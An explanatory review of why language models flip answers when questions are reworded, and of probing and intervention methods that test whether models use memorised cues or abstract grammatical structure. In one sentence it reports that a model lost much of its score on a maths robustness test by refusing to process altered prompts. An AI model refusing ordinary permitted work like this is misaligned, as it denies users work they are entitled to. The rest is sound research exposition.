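# Explaining language model failures under rewording: whether internal mechanisms separate memorised cues from abstract structure

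## Failures under rewording and the explanations in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a passage. Developers train these programs on very large collections of writing, and people use them to answer questions and solve problems. A model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone rephrases it, misspells a word or swaps one person's name for another, even though the correct answer is the same.

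There are two competing kinds of explanation for failures under rewording. The first is that the model never worked out the answer. It had memorised the question or relied on a telltale word, and the new wording removed what it relied on. The second is that the model does compute its answer from the structure of the question, but the new wording disrupted the computation at some point. Right and wrong answers alone often can't distinguish the two. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the calculations inside a trained network, offers a more direct way to look for the difference. Grammar is a good test case because linguists can state exactly which relation a correct answer depends on.

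### What a flip looks like

ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, includes the question "Which is a renewable resource?" A language model that had to rank the listed options put "trees" first. When the question became "Which isss aaaa renewable resource?", with the same options, the model put "aluminum" first. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, prints this case and eleven like it. Researchers call such a case a flip, and *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which traces flips on arithmetic problems through a model's layers, writes the definition as a product:

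flip(q, q′) = 1[f(q) = a\*] · 1[f(q′) ≠ a\*]

Here q is the original question, q′ the altered one, f the model's answer and a\* the correct answer. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 only when the model answers q correctly and q′ incorrectly.

The twelve cases are hand-picked, and Tran does not name the models. Over all 1,172 questions, stretching letters lowered accuracy by only 1.88 percentage points on average. But a small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. Swapping easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", left accuracy nearly unchanged on every model but changed around fifty answers on each, with about as many going from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

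### Kinds of perturbation

An input perturbation is a change to the input that should not change the correct answer. Tran catalogues 68 of them. What each kind leaves unchanged in the input matters most for distinguishing memorised cues from abstract structure.

A paraphrase changes the words, the grammar or both, but keeps the meaning. Changing a number's format, as from "$5" to "5 dollars", also keeps the meaning, as does a typo if the reader can tell what was intended. A name swap, such as replacing Omar with Sophie in a problem about apples, strictly changes the meaning but leaves the arithmetic the same.

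Other changes keep only the grammar. Researchers can replace the content words with unrelated words of the same part of speech, so that "the key to the cabinets" becomes "the cloud to the spoons". The result is meaningless, but the subject is in the same position and still singular, so the verb must be singular too. Researchers can also insert an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number (singular or plural). The added noun changes the sentence's meaning, but the verb should keep the same form.

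Experimenters need to check whether an edit preserves meaning, because otherwise they may count a sensible response to a changed question as a flip. Tran used a second language model to compare originals with edited versions. In a trial on just six texts, that model classified the meaning as unchanged for every formatting change but for only 74% of word-level edits.

### How often current models fail

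*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest measurement from that year. It applied groups of edits to six multiple-choice tests and recorded the worst loss of accuracy within each group. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 percentage points under word-level noise, such as typos and stray spaces, and 0.38 under paraphrase. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.32 and 5.66. Claude's small paraphrase figure may understate how much rewording affects it, because another language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that such rewriting can standardise a question and make it easier.

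These losses of accuracy can hide flips in both directions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counted flips question by question, with random sampling of answers switched off so that only the wording varied. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% correctly as originally worded and 58.5% correctly in every wording tried. So roughly 23% of the questions it first got right went wrong in at least one paraphrase. This count is strict, because each added paraphrase is another chance to fail, and even a 2% rate of faulty paraphrases adds up over several per question. A more lenient count, which includes only questions the model fails in most wordings, gives 5.8%.

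Newer models do better on some tests. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 structural changes, harsher than ordinary paraphrase, to contest mathematics problems and reports average losses of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the altered prompts rather than because its reasoning failed. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four models from 2025 or earlier on school mathematics and found that the stronger ones stayed steady under paraphrase, typos and reformatting. All four fell below 80% of their baseline when the prompt contained conflicting instructions.

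The evidence on whether step-by-step reasoning helps is mixed. Faghih and colleagues found that it made the Qwen 3 models more accurate and more consistent. Romanou and colleagues measured a small benefit for Claude Opus 4.5, which lost 2.38 points under word-level noise with reasoning and 2.79 without it. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the reverse for GPT-5.4, whose accuracy fell more in thinking mode than in standard mode when the prompt contained keyboard errors. The average drop in thinking mode was 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1. That test used samples of 100, so it is a weak basis for a general rule.

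Some apparent flips come from the scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options instead of having it write an answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the options themselves and recorded 149 English answers that went from right to wrong and 102 that went the other way. In one genetics question, the rewording shortened a wrong option from "Genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations" to "Genes can skip generations". The short, familiar phrase was far more probable as a piece of English and scored above the correct answer, so the flip may have had nothing to do with the model's knowledge of genetics. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) cites earlier work for the similar point that part of the measured sensitivity can come from the evaluation. This objection does not apply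 to the renewable-resource flip, because its options stayed fixed.

### Cues, memorisation and abstract structure

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces the dispute behind these results to the mid-twentieth century, when Claude Shannon predicted letters from the statistics of preceding letters and Noam Chomsky argued that speakers apply unconscious rules to hierarchical structures. To test the question in a language model, experimenters need a definition of each term that they can apply.

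A *surface cue* is a property of the wording, such as a particular word or the nearest noun, that predicts the answer without determining it. Researchers can test whether a model relies on a cue by changing the correct answer while keeping the cue. A model that relies on the cue will still give the old answer.

*Memorisation* means producing an answer by retrieving a stored item or association instead of applying a rule that would also cover new cases. Its sign is that the model succeeds on items from its training text but fails on new items of the same form.

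*Abstract structure* is a relation, such as "subject of this verb", that stays the same whatever words fill it. A model that uses abstract structure should change its answer when the relation changes, but not when only the words change.

These categories are not cleanly separated. Memorisation is often the right method, since no rule yields the fact that Paris is in France and a model must have stored it. Sensitivity to wording also doesn't prove that a model memorised the test. Faghih and colleagues found that, of the TruthfulQA questions GPT-4.1 missed in their original wording, it answered 13.5% correctly on most of the paraphrases. If memory of the published wording fully explained the sensitivity, rewording should only lower accuracy. Rules can also be partly built from stored examples. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, suggests that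 models may learn many grammatical rules mainly from memorised examples, so that success depends on the particular words and structures in the training text.

A cue that is itself grammatical is the hardest case for a simple division between memorised cues and abstract structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. They further trained OLMo-2, an open family of models, on 21,606 artificial examples in which each subject area had its own template. For example, sentences linking a place to its country had a different grammatical structure from sentences linking a work to its genre. The wording was deliberately vague ("is generally understood to have a fundamental association with") so that it would not reveal the subject area.

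They then tested the same pairs of names in their own template and in a template borrowed from another area. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 0.94 in the home template and 0.40 in the borrowed one. Replacing key words in the home template with antonyms gave a score of 0.93, the same as replacing them with synonyms. So the model's answers depended heavily on the grammatical shape of the template and hardly at all on the meaning of its connecting words.

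Shaib and colleagues use patterns of success and failure across rewordings to distinguish several faults. A model that had memorised whole prompts would do well only on the exact wording. One that had memorised the pair Paris–France would do well on every version, including those with borrowed templates. A model that relied on particular words would succeed with synonyms and fail with antonyms. One that relied on the template would succeed with both, but its performance would drop sharply in the borrowed template.

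Their results fit this last pattern only in part. The pattern also requires high scores when random words fill the home template, but the three models scored only 0.13 to 0.24 in that test. The paper's most striking example, in which "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" still yields "France", is therefore not typical, and the antonym result is the better evidence. GPT-4o's score on a sentiment task fell similarly, from 0.69 to 0.36 with synonyms. Shaib and colleagues call that result speculative because they cannot confirm what GPT-4o was trained on.

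A template of this kind is abstract because any words of the right type can fill it. It is also a cue, because it does not determine whether "France" is correct. Showing that a model generalises over words therefore does not show that it uses the relation the answer depends on.

### One phrase, three explanations

A model that has read "The key to the cabinets" may have to choose between "is" and "are" as the next word. The correct verb is "is", because the subject is "key"; "cabinets" is an attractor, a noun that can lead to the wrong choice of verb. People make agreement errors here too, and psychologists have long used such phrases to provoke them.

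If the model answers "is", it might be recalling a stored phrase, having met these words followed by "is" in training, or it might be using a subject-tracking rule, which makes the verb agree in number with its subject. A nearest-noun rule, which makes the verb agree in number with the closest preceding noun, would have produced "are". The table adds three perturbations.

| Input | Stored phrase | Nearest-noun rule | Subject-tracking rule |
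|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "The key to the cabinets" | is | are | is |
| Paraphrase: "The cabinets' key" | no match | is | is |
| Nonsense words: "The cloud to the spoons" | no match | are | is |
| Inserted attractor: "The key to the cabinets in the hallways" | is, if a partial match is enough | are | is |

The stored phrase and the subject-tracking rule give the same answer on the original. On the paraphrase, the subject-tracking rule gives the same answer as the nearest-noun rule, so a correct answer doesn't show which of these two rules the model used. The extra attractor makes the two rules give different answers, but it may not reveal reliance on a stored phrase.

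Passing the nonsense row does not prove that a model tracks the subject. A model that finds no match must still output something, and since "is" is more common in English than "are", a guess would often be right. Testing the mirror image as well, "The clouds to the spoon", separates the two explanations, because guessing by frequency gives "is" and tracking the subject gives "are". A rule that copies the number of the first noun would still pass both nonsense tests, but it fails on the paraphrase "The cabinets' key", where the first noun is plural and the subject is singular. Each added test rules out a rival explanation, but an ingenious critic can usually propose another.

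Failures are also hard to interpret, because different causes can produce the same wrong output. Suppose the model gets the original right but continues "The cloud to the spoons" with "are". It may have no rule for tracking the subject. It may instead have a rule that was outweighed by a strong plural signal from "spoons", or one that failed to identify the subject in such an odd sentence. These causes would call for different remedies.

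Computational linguists studied this problem well before the current models. In 2016 Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg tested recurrent networks, an earlier design that reads text one word at a time, on agreement in natural sentences, and found more errors when attractors intervened. A network could do well on natural sentences just by learning which nouns go with which verbs, so in 2018 Kristina Gulordava and colleagues made nonsense sentences by keeping the grammar and replacing the content words at random. In Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, recurrent networks still chose the right form well above chance, though less often than in the original sentences. The drop suggests that familiar word combinations had been helping. The remaining success could come from a grammatical rule or from a good shortcut based on parts of speech.

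Researchers have since run such tests on newer models using minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the property being tested, such as "the boy eats" and "the boy eat". According to Chang and Bergen, models generally give the grammatical version a higher probability, even when a clause like "who had three dogs" separates the subject from the verb. The models' accuracy still varies with the nouns, verbs and distractors used.

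### What there is to look at inside

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Chang and Bergen's example, "preposterous" is split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous". A typo that looks trivial to a reader can replace one familiar token with several rare ones.

The model then assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through perhaps 10 to 100 layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each token position, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A layer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last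 position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including "is" and "are".

The last position in "The key to the cabinets" is "cabinets", so the three explanations imply different movements of information inside the model. If the model tracks the subject, attention heads must bring the number of "key" forward from an earlier position. If it follows the nearest noun, it needs no such transfer, because the plural is already in place. If it relies on a stored phrase, it must gather the identities of several words and then retrieve what usually follows them.

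Researchers look for these differences with three kinds of tool. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, from the model's activations, the numbers its components produce while processing an input. An intervention changes an activation, for instance by copying in the matching one from a run on "The keys to the cabinets", to test whether the model's preference moves from "is" to "are". A circuit is a subset of components and connections thought to carry out a particular behaviour, and researchers have proposed one for subject-verb agreement.

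## Reading grammar out of activations with probes

To build a probe, a researcher starts with a trained model and leaves it unchanged. Suppose she wants to know whether the grammatical number of "key" is available to the model when it chooses a verb after "The key to the cabinets". She runs the model on a few thousand similar phrases and saves the residual stream vector at the last word of each, from one layer. She labels each phrase 0 if its subject is singular and 1 if it is plural.

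The simplest probe multiplies every number in the saved vector by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "plural" if the total is above zero. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on phrases outside its training set and reports the share it labels correctly. She usually repeats the training and testing for every layer.

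The phrases need to include every combination of singular and plural for the subject and the second noun. If the two nouns always matched in number, the probe could score 100% by reading the number of the last word. The probe's position also matters, because at "key" it could succeed from the identity of the word alone, whereas at "cabinets" it can succeed only if the model has carried information about "key" forward.

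### The structural probe

A subject's number is a single label, but a sentence's grammar consists of relations between words. Linguists often draw these relations as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word that governs it. "The key to the cabinets fits well" has seven words and six links: The–key, key–to, to–cabinets, the–cabinets, key–fits and fits–well.

The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Key" and "fits" are four places apart in the sentence but one link apart in the tree, while "cabinets" and "fits" are next to each other but three links apart. A model that had these distances could match the verb to its subject and ignore the attractor.

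Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for such distances in the geometry of a model's activations. Their structural probe takes the vectors of two words, hᵢ and hⱼ, subtracts one from the other, multiplies the result by a matrix B and adds up the squares:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

B is the only part that the probe learns. It is a linear map, which can shrink the directions that carry other information and keep those that carry the tree. Training uses sentences whose trees linguists have already drawn, and looks for the B that minimises

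Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

where d_T is the tree distance between two words and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences, which contain more pairs, from dominating.

Squared distance suits trees because it can equal the number of links between two words. If every link is a step of length 1 in its own direction, at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras two words that are two links apart are √2 apart in a straight line, so their squared distance is 2. Words three links apart have a squared distance of 3, and so on. A space with enough dimensions can therefore represent any tree exactly, though real activations only approximate this.

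The last step turns the distances back into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. An algorithm can build it by going through the pairs from closest to farthest and adding each link unless it would close a loop. The table shows this process for the example sentence, using invented distances. The 14 pairs left out are all farther apart than those shown.

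| Pair | Places apart | Tree distance | Squared distance from probe | Link added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the–cabinets | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | yes |
| The–key | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | yes |
| fits–well | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | yes |
| to–cabinets | 2 | 1 | 1.1 | yes |
| cabinets–fits | 1 | 3 | 1.3 | yes, wrongly |
| key–to | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | yes |
| key–fits | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | no, it would close a loop |

Five of the six true links are in the result, so the score is 5/6, or 83%. Researchers call this the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), because it ignores which word governs which and what the relation is. The missing link is key–fits, which determines the form of the verb. Joining each word to the next would have found four of the six links without using any grammar.

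On sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, Hewitt and Manning's probe scored 82.5% with BERT-large, a 2018 transformer trained to fill in missing words. A baseline that joins neighbouring words scored 48.9%. ELMo, an older recurrent model, gives the fairest comparison. It scored 77.0%, and still scored 59.8% when Hewitt and Manning kept its basic word vectors but replaced its trained layers with a random network. So training those layers accounts for about 17 points of ELMo's score, and much of the rest is available from word identity and position. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still follows the same protocol.

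The error in the worked example also happens in practice. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested the structural probe and a later extension of it on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using sentences that varied one feature at a time. In sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to the attractor as well as to the subject. Even without an attractor, accuracy on the subject-verb link fell by about 40 percentage points when adverbs pushed the verb three words away from its subject.

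### Control tasks

A probe can score well because of what it learned in its own training rather than what the model encodes. A large enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any labelling of the vectors, as long as the vectors differ from word to word. It could label "key" a noun and "fits" a verb by memorising the label for each word, even if the model itself doesn't group words into nouns and verbs.

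Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Key" might always be an adverb and "cabinets" always a conjunction. No language model has learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word goes with which label. They then trained the same kind of probe on the real labels and on the random ones and defined

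selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising labels. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a point.

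Memorisation was a bigger problem for grammatical links. A probe that picked each word's governing word scored 89.0% on real links. It scored 82.4% on a control task that randomly assigned each word to attach always to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. A probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on the control than on the real task.

Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Earlier studies had found parts of speech slightly easier to read from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang got the same result with a linear probe, whose accuracy was 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may be only because word identities are easier to read there.

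High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe got its score by memorising a word list, but the probe may still rely on cues that generalise across words, such as position or typical word order. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task with random parts of speech, which made it look unselective, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the high control score to the activations, which contain the identity of each word. A probe may therefore solve the control task by reading word identity from the activations, so its control score doesn't measure the probe alone.

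Researchers still use the technique. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, recommends selectivity as a baseline check, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to test for a different shortcut. Its probes predict which intermediate states in a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

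### Nonsense words

Testing a probe on random labels does not rule out that it relies on word meanings. In "The chef cooked the soup", anyone who knows what chefs and soup are can guess the subject. A probe could pick up the same associations from word vectors and produce a correct tree without using grammatical information.

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) used invented words to remove these associations. They trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on sentences like "The brank to the splonts fits well", which kept the function words, endings and syntax trees of the original sentences. If the probes relied only on grammar, their scores should not have changed.

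The scores fell for every model. One of the two probes, a small parser trained to predict the spanning tree directly, lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. It still scored 20.4 points higher on BERT than on word vectors without context. For the structural probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured the correlation between true and predicted distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 dropped to 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by joining neighbouring words.

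If a probe's score holds up on invented words, it cannot depend on what the content words mean. A drop in the score is ambiguous, because the probe was trained only on real words and the vectors of invented words may be unlike any in its training data, even if the model parses the sentence correctly. For this reason, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew no conclusion about the models and suggested training probes on nonsense as well. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a word's predictability in context made little difference to their probes, which suggests that surprising combinations of real words are less of a problem than unfamiliar words. Probes for other properties face the same difficulty, and researchers have tested whether probes for truth still work on paraphrased text.

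The probe's design also affects the score. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, a conventional parser with the same number and arrangement of weights as the structural probe scored 11.1 UUAS points higher in English. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence about which one has the better grammar.

### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

If probes recover the grammar that a model relies on, models whose syntax trees are easier to recover should make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, several versions of Llama, and models such as RoBERTa that process a sentence in both directions.

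For each model, they trained three grammar probes on newspaper sentences: a structural probe, an orthogonal probe and a governing-word probe. The orthogonal probe rotates the space and stretches each axis instead of applying an unrestricted matrix. The governing-word probe identifies each word's governing word, so it also learns the direction of the links. They kept the best-performing layer for each model.

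They also trained a control probe on a non-grammatical task, predicting how similar two words are according to GloVe, a set of word vectors that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They compared only words with the same part of speech so that the probe could not use grammatical categories. If some models simply have better activations in general, this probe should perform better on those models.

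The measure of grammatical behaviour was BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs that cover 13 grammatical phenomena. One pair is "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". A model passes if it gives the grammatical version the higher probability. Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a straight line across the 32 models,

y = β₀ + β₁x + ε

where y is a model's accuracy on the pairs, x is its probe score on the grammatical sentences and ε is the error. In a second version they added the control probe's score as another predictor.

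| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Governing word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Word-similarity control | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

None of these relationships is statistically significant, and the strongest explains about 5% of the variation between models. The control does about as well as the structural probe. The structural probe's slope is slightly negative on subject-verb agreement, where a readable syntax tree should help most.

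Anaphor agreement, the matching of words like "herself" to the person they refer to, was the one exception. The structural and orthogonal probes both predicted accuracy on it (p = 0.019 and 0.002 after correction for the number of phenomena tested), but the governing-word probe did not. Agarwal and colleagues suspect a coincidence, because the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as strongly (p = 0.009), and grammar trees are not a plausible explanation for that result.

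For four difficult sets of pairs, they then identified a critical edge, the single link that should settle the choice, such as prints–aggravate in the example. They checked whether the structural probe had found this edge and whether the model had chosen the right sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models.

Match rates this close to a coin toss don't show on their own that the probe's success is unrelated to the model's. A match rate depends heavily on how often each succeeds, and those success rates varied widely between models in these sets. If a model chooses correctly on 90% of pairs and the probe finds the edge in 50%, for example, the match rate has to fall between 40% and 60%. It reaches 60% only if the model also gets right every pair the probe gets right.

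Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem with a further test within each model, comparing probe scores on the sentences the model judged correctly with scores on those it misjudged. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher probe scores on the sentences they judged correctly.

The null result across models is weaker than it first appears. Most of the models do well on BLiMP, so there is little variation for any predictor to explain. With 32 models, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant, and about 0.5 for the strongest of 13 phenomena to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The structural probe's slope and p-value imply a 95% interval for the slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship, but also with a three-point rise in grammatical accuracy for every ten-point rise in probe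 score.

The regression also compares models with each other, while the dispute about flips concerns what happens inside one model. Even if every model in the sample used its tree for every agreement decision, the regression could come out flat, because the trees might all be good enough and differ only in how well a linear map could extract them. The study does undermine using a probe score as a substitute for testing behaviour.

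### Word distance, variety and abstraction

An average over all links can hide large differences between kinds of link. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the structural probe separately on 42 grammatical relations, across five models from BERT-base to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

Passive auxiliary verbs and fixed expressions such as "up to" ranked near the top. The link between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause ranked near the bottom, as between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Rarity does not explain the difference, since the test data contained about as many adverbial clauses as passive auxiliaries.

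Two properties predicted most of the variation. One was distance in the sentence. The other was the variety of words that can govern the relation, which Vigneaux and colleagues measured with a form of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of cases in which word x is the governing word, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words on a scale from 0 to 1. Four equally common and wholly unrelated governing words give H = 2. Four interchangeable ones give H = 0, because for this purpose they count as a single word. For BERT-base the fitted equation was

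score ≈ 1.045 − 0.082 H − 0.252 (mean log distance) + 0.163 (spread of log distance)

and it accounted for 74% of the variation between relations. Each doubling in the effective number of different governing words went with a score about 8 points lower, at a given distance. The other four models gave the same signs, with 61% to 75% of the variation explained. The variety of the governed words had no comparable effect.

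Vigneaux and colleagues interpret this as a measurable limit on abstraction. In their view, an abstract relation should group very different cases under one rule, so a probe should read it equally well however varied the words are. They also tested a model trained on sentences with shuffled word order. The probe recovered 9% of links in that model, against 82% in BERT-base, and the pattern disappeared. This suggests that the pattern doesn't come from the annotated sentences or the scoring method alone, although any pattern would be hard to detect when scores are so low on every relation.

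The regression is weaker evidence against abstraction in the models than it appears. A single linear map has to work for every word in the vocabulary, which is hard when the words are dissimilar, even if the model treats them all alike. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022) reports the same effect of vocabulary and attributes it to the limits of a linear probe, since a full parser trained on the same task was less affected. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join neighbouring words, which biases a probe towards short links regardless of what the model represents. People also find long-distance links harder, and few linguists would take that as evidence that people lack abstract grammar.

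Comparing different relations also confounds variety with other differences between them, such as those between "up to" and an adverbial clause. A sharper test would take one relation, such as subject and verb, and change only the words while keeping the distance fixed.

The top-ranked relations may give more reason to doubt that a high score is a sign of abstract structure. Fixed expressions scored among the best in BERT-base and among the worst in the shuffled model, so a probe's success on them depends on words appearing next to each other in a set order. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that models may learn such relations by detecting short word sequences, which would be a form of memorisation.

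### Information that is present but perhaps not used

All these results show what someone can extract from activations, not whether the model uses that information when it picks a word. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an accessible account of the method by its inventors, makes this point about agreement. The probe works on a complete sentence, which already contains the correct verb form. A model choosing between "is" and "are" after "The key to the cabinets" doesn't have that verb to draw on. Agarwal and colleagues looked for their critical edges in the grammatical version of each pair, so the same limitation applies to that result.

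To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the model's activations, but the probe can mislead them about which ones to change. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, split BERT's 768-number vectors in half and estimated how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the syntax tree. The halves gave 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information), and the whole vector gave 2.7, so most of the information about depth is in both halves. A probe may rely on one copy while later layers use the other. A researcher who edits the probe's copy will then see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model ignores grammar.

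To solve this problem, Tucker and colleagues hid a random part of the vector at each training step, so that the probe had to learn every copy. Edits guided by these probes changed the answers of a question-answering version of BERT, where earlier work had found no effect. In two versions trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the edits changed the output by less than 1%. Both models answered "yes" to every test item with or without the edits, so the test provides little evidence about how they handle grammar when they do distinguish between items.

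The same ambiguity arises when a model flips to the wrong verb form. If a model continues "The cloud to the spoons" with "are" while a probe at "spoons" still reads the subject as singular, the plural noun may have outweighed the subject's correctly encoded number, or the probe may be reading a copy of that number that doesn't affect the choice of verb.

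## Whether probe results survive paraphrase

A flip involves two wordings, so a probe can help explain it only if the probe's output means the same thing in both. Researchers check this with a frozen-probe test, in which they train a probe on one wording of a set of items, fix its weights, and evaluate it on reworded versions of other items. This test is mostly used on truth probes, which take a model's activations on a statement such as "Paris is in France" and should score true statements higher than false ones.

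The usual measure is AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly but in reverse order.

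AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores. If a rewording halved all six scores, the AUC would still be 0.78, but a cutoff of 0.5 would classify every statement as false.

A researcher can also train a new probe on the reworded statements. This refitted probe tests whether any direction in the activations separates true from false in the new wording, while the frozen probe tests whether the old direction still does. If a model encoded truth along one direction for formal sentences and another for slang, a probe refitted on slang would succeed where one trained on formal sentences and then frozen would fail.

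### Truth becomes harder to read in unfamiliar text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether models give unstable answers because their internal representation of the facts is unstable. They tested ten open models from four families (Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo and OLMo 2) on four datasets. True-False consists of simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, while TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU (a large collection of exam questions) pair questions with right or wrong answers. They then added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish.

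They measured truthfulness with a linear probe, a probe with three hidden layers, and P(True), which needs no probe. For P(True), the model is given six worked examples and a new statement to label A for correct or B for incorrect. The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B.

To measure how far each altered statement was from familiar text, they used perplexity:

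PPL(u) = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) )

Here u is a text of N tokens, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and lower probabilities give a higher perplexity. Versions of the True-False set with higher perplexity tended to contain six-token sequences that were rarer in OLMo's publicly available training text (a correlation of −0.69).

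On the original True-False statements, P(True) and both probes each achieved an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. Their AUCs fell as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.64 for P(True) and about −0.45 for each probe. The non-linear probe's slope was much steeper on MMLU, at −1.76. Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with a single predictor cannot be below −1, so the slopes are better for ranking models and datasets than for measuring how much AUC was lost.

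The decline was at least as steep on MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in their usual form. For the non-linear probe, the slope was −0.67 on those questions and −0.53 on the full set. So even when the model answers the original question correctly, a probe may not be able to detect truth after the wording changes.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the decline occurs in every model they test, but the Gemma 3 results hardly fit. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the non-linear probe's slope was only −0.07 on True-False and slightly positive on MMLU. The linear probe's slope was 0.00, with an error of 0.00, on all four datasets. This looks more like a probe that never learned to separate true from false than like perfect robustness. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of model sizes because of the same problem. Its AUC started at 0.59, so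 it had little room to fall.

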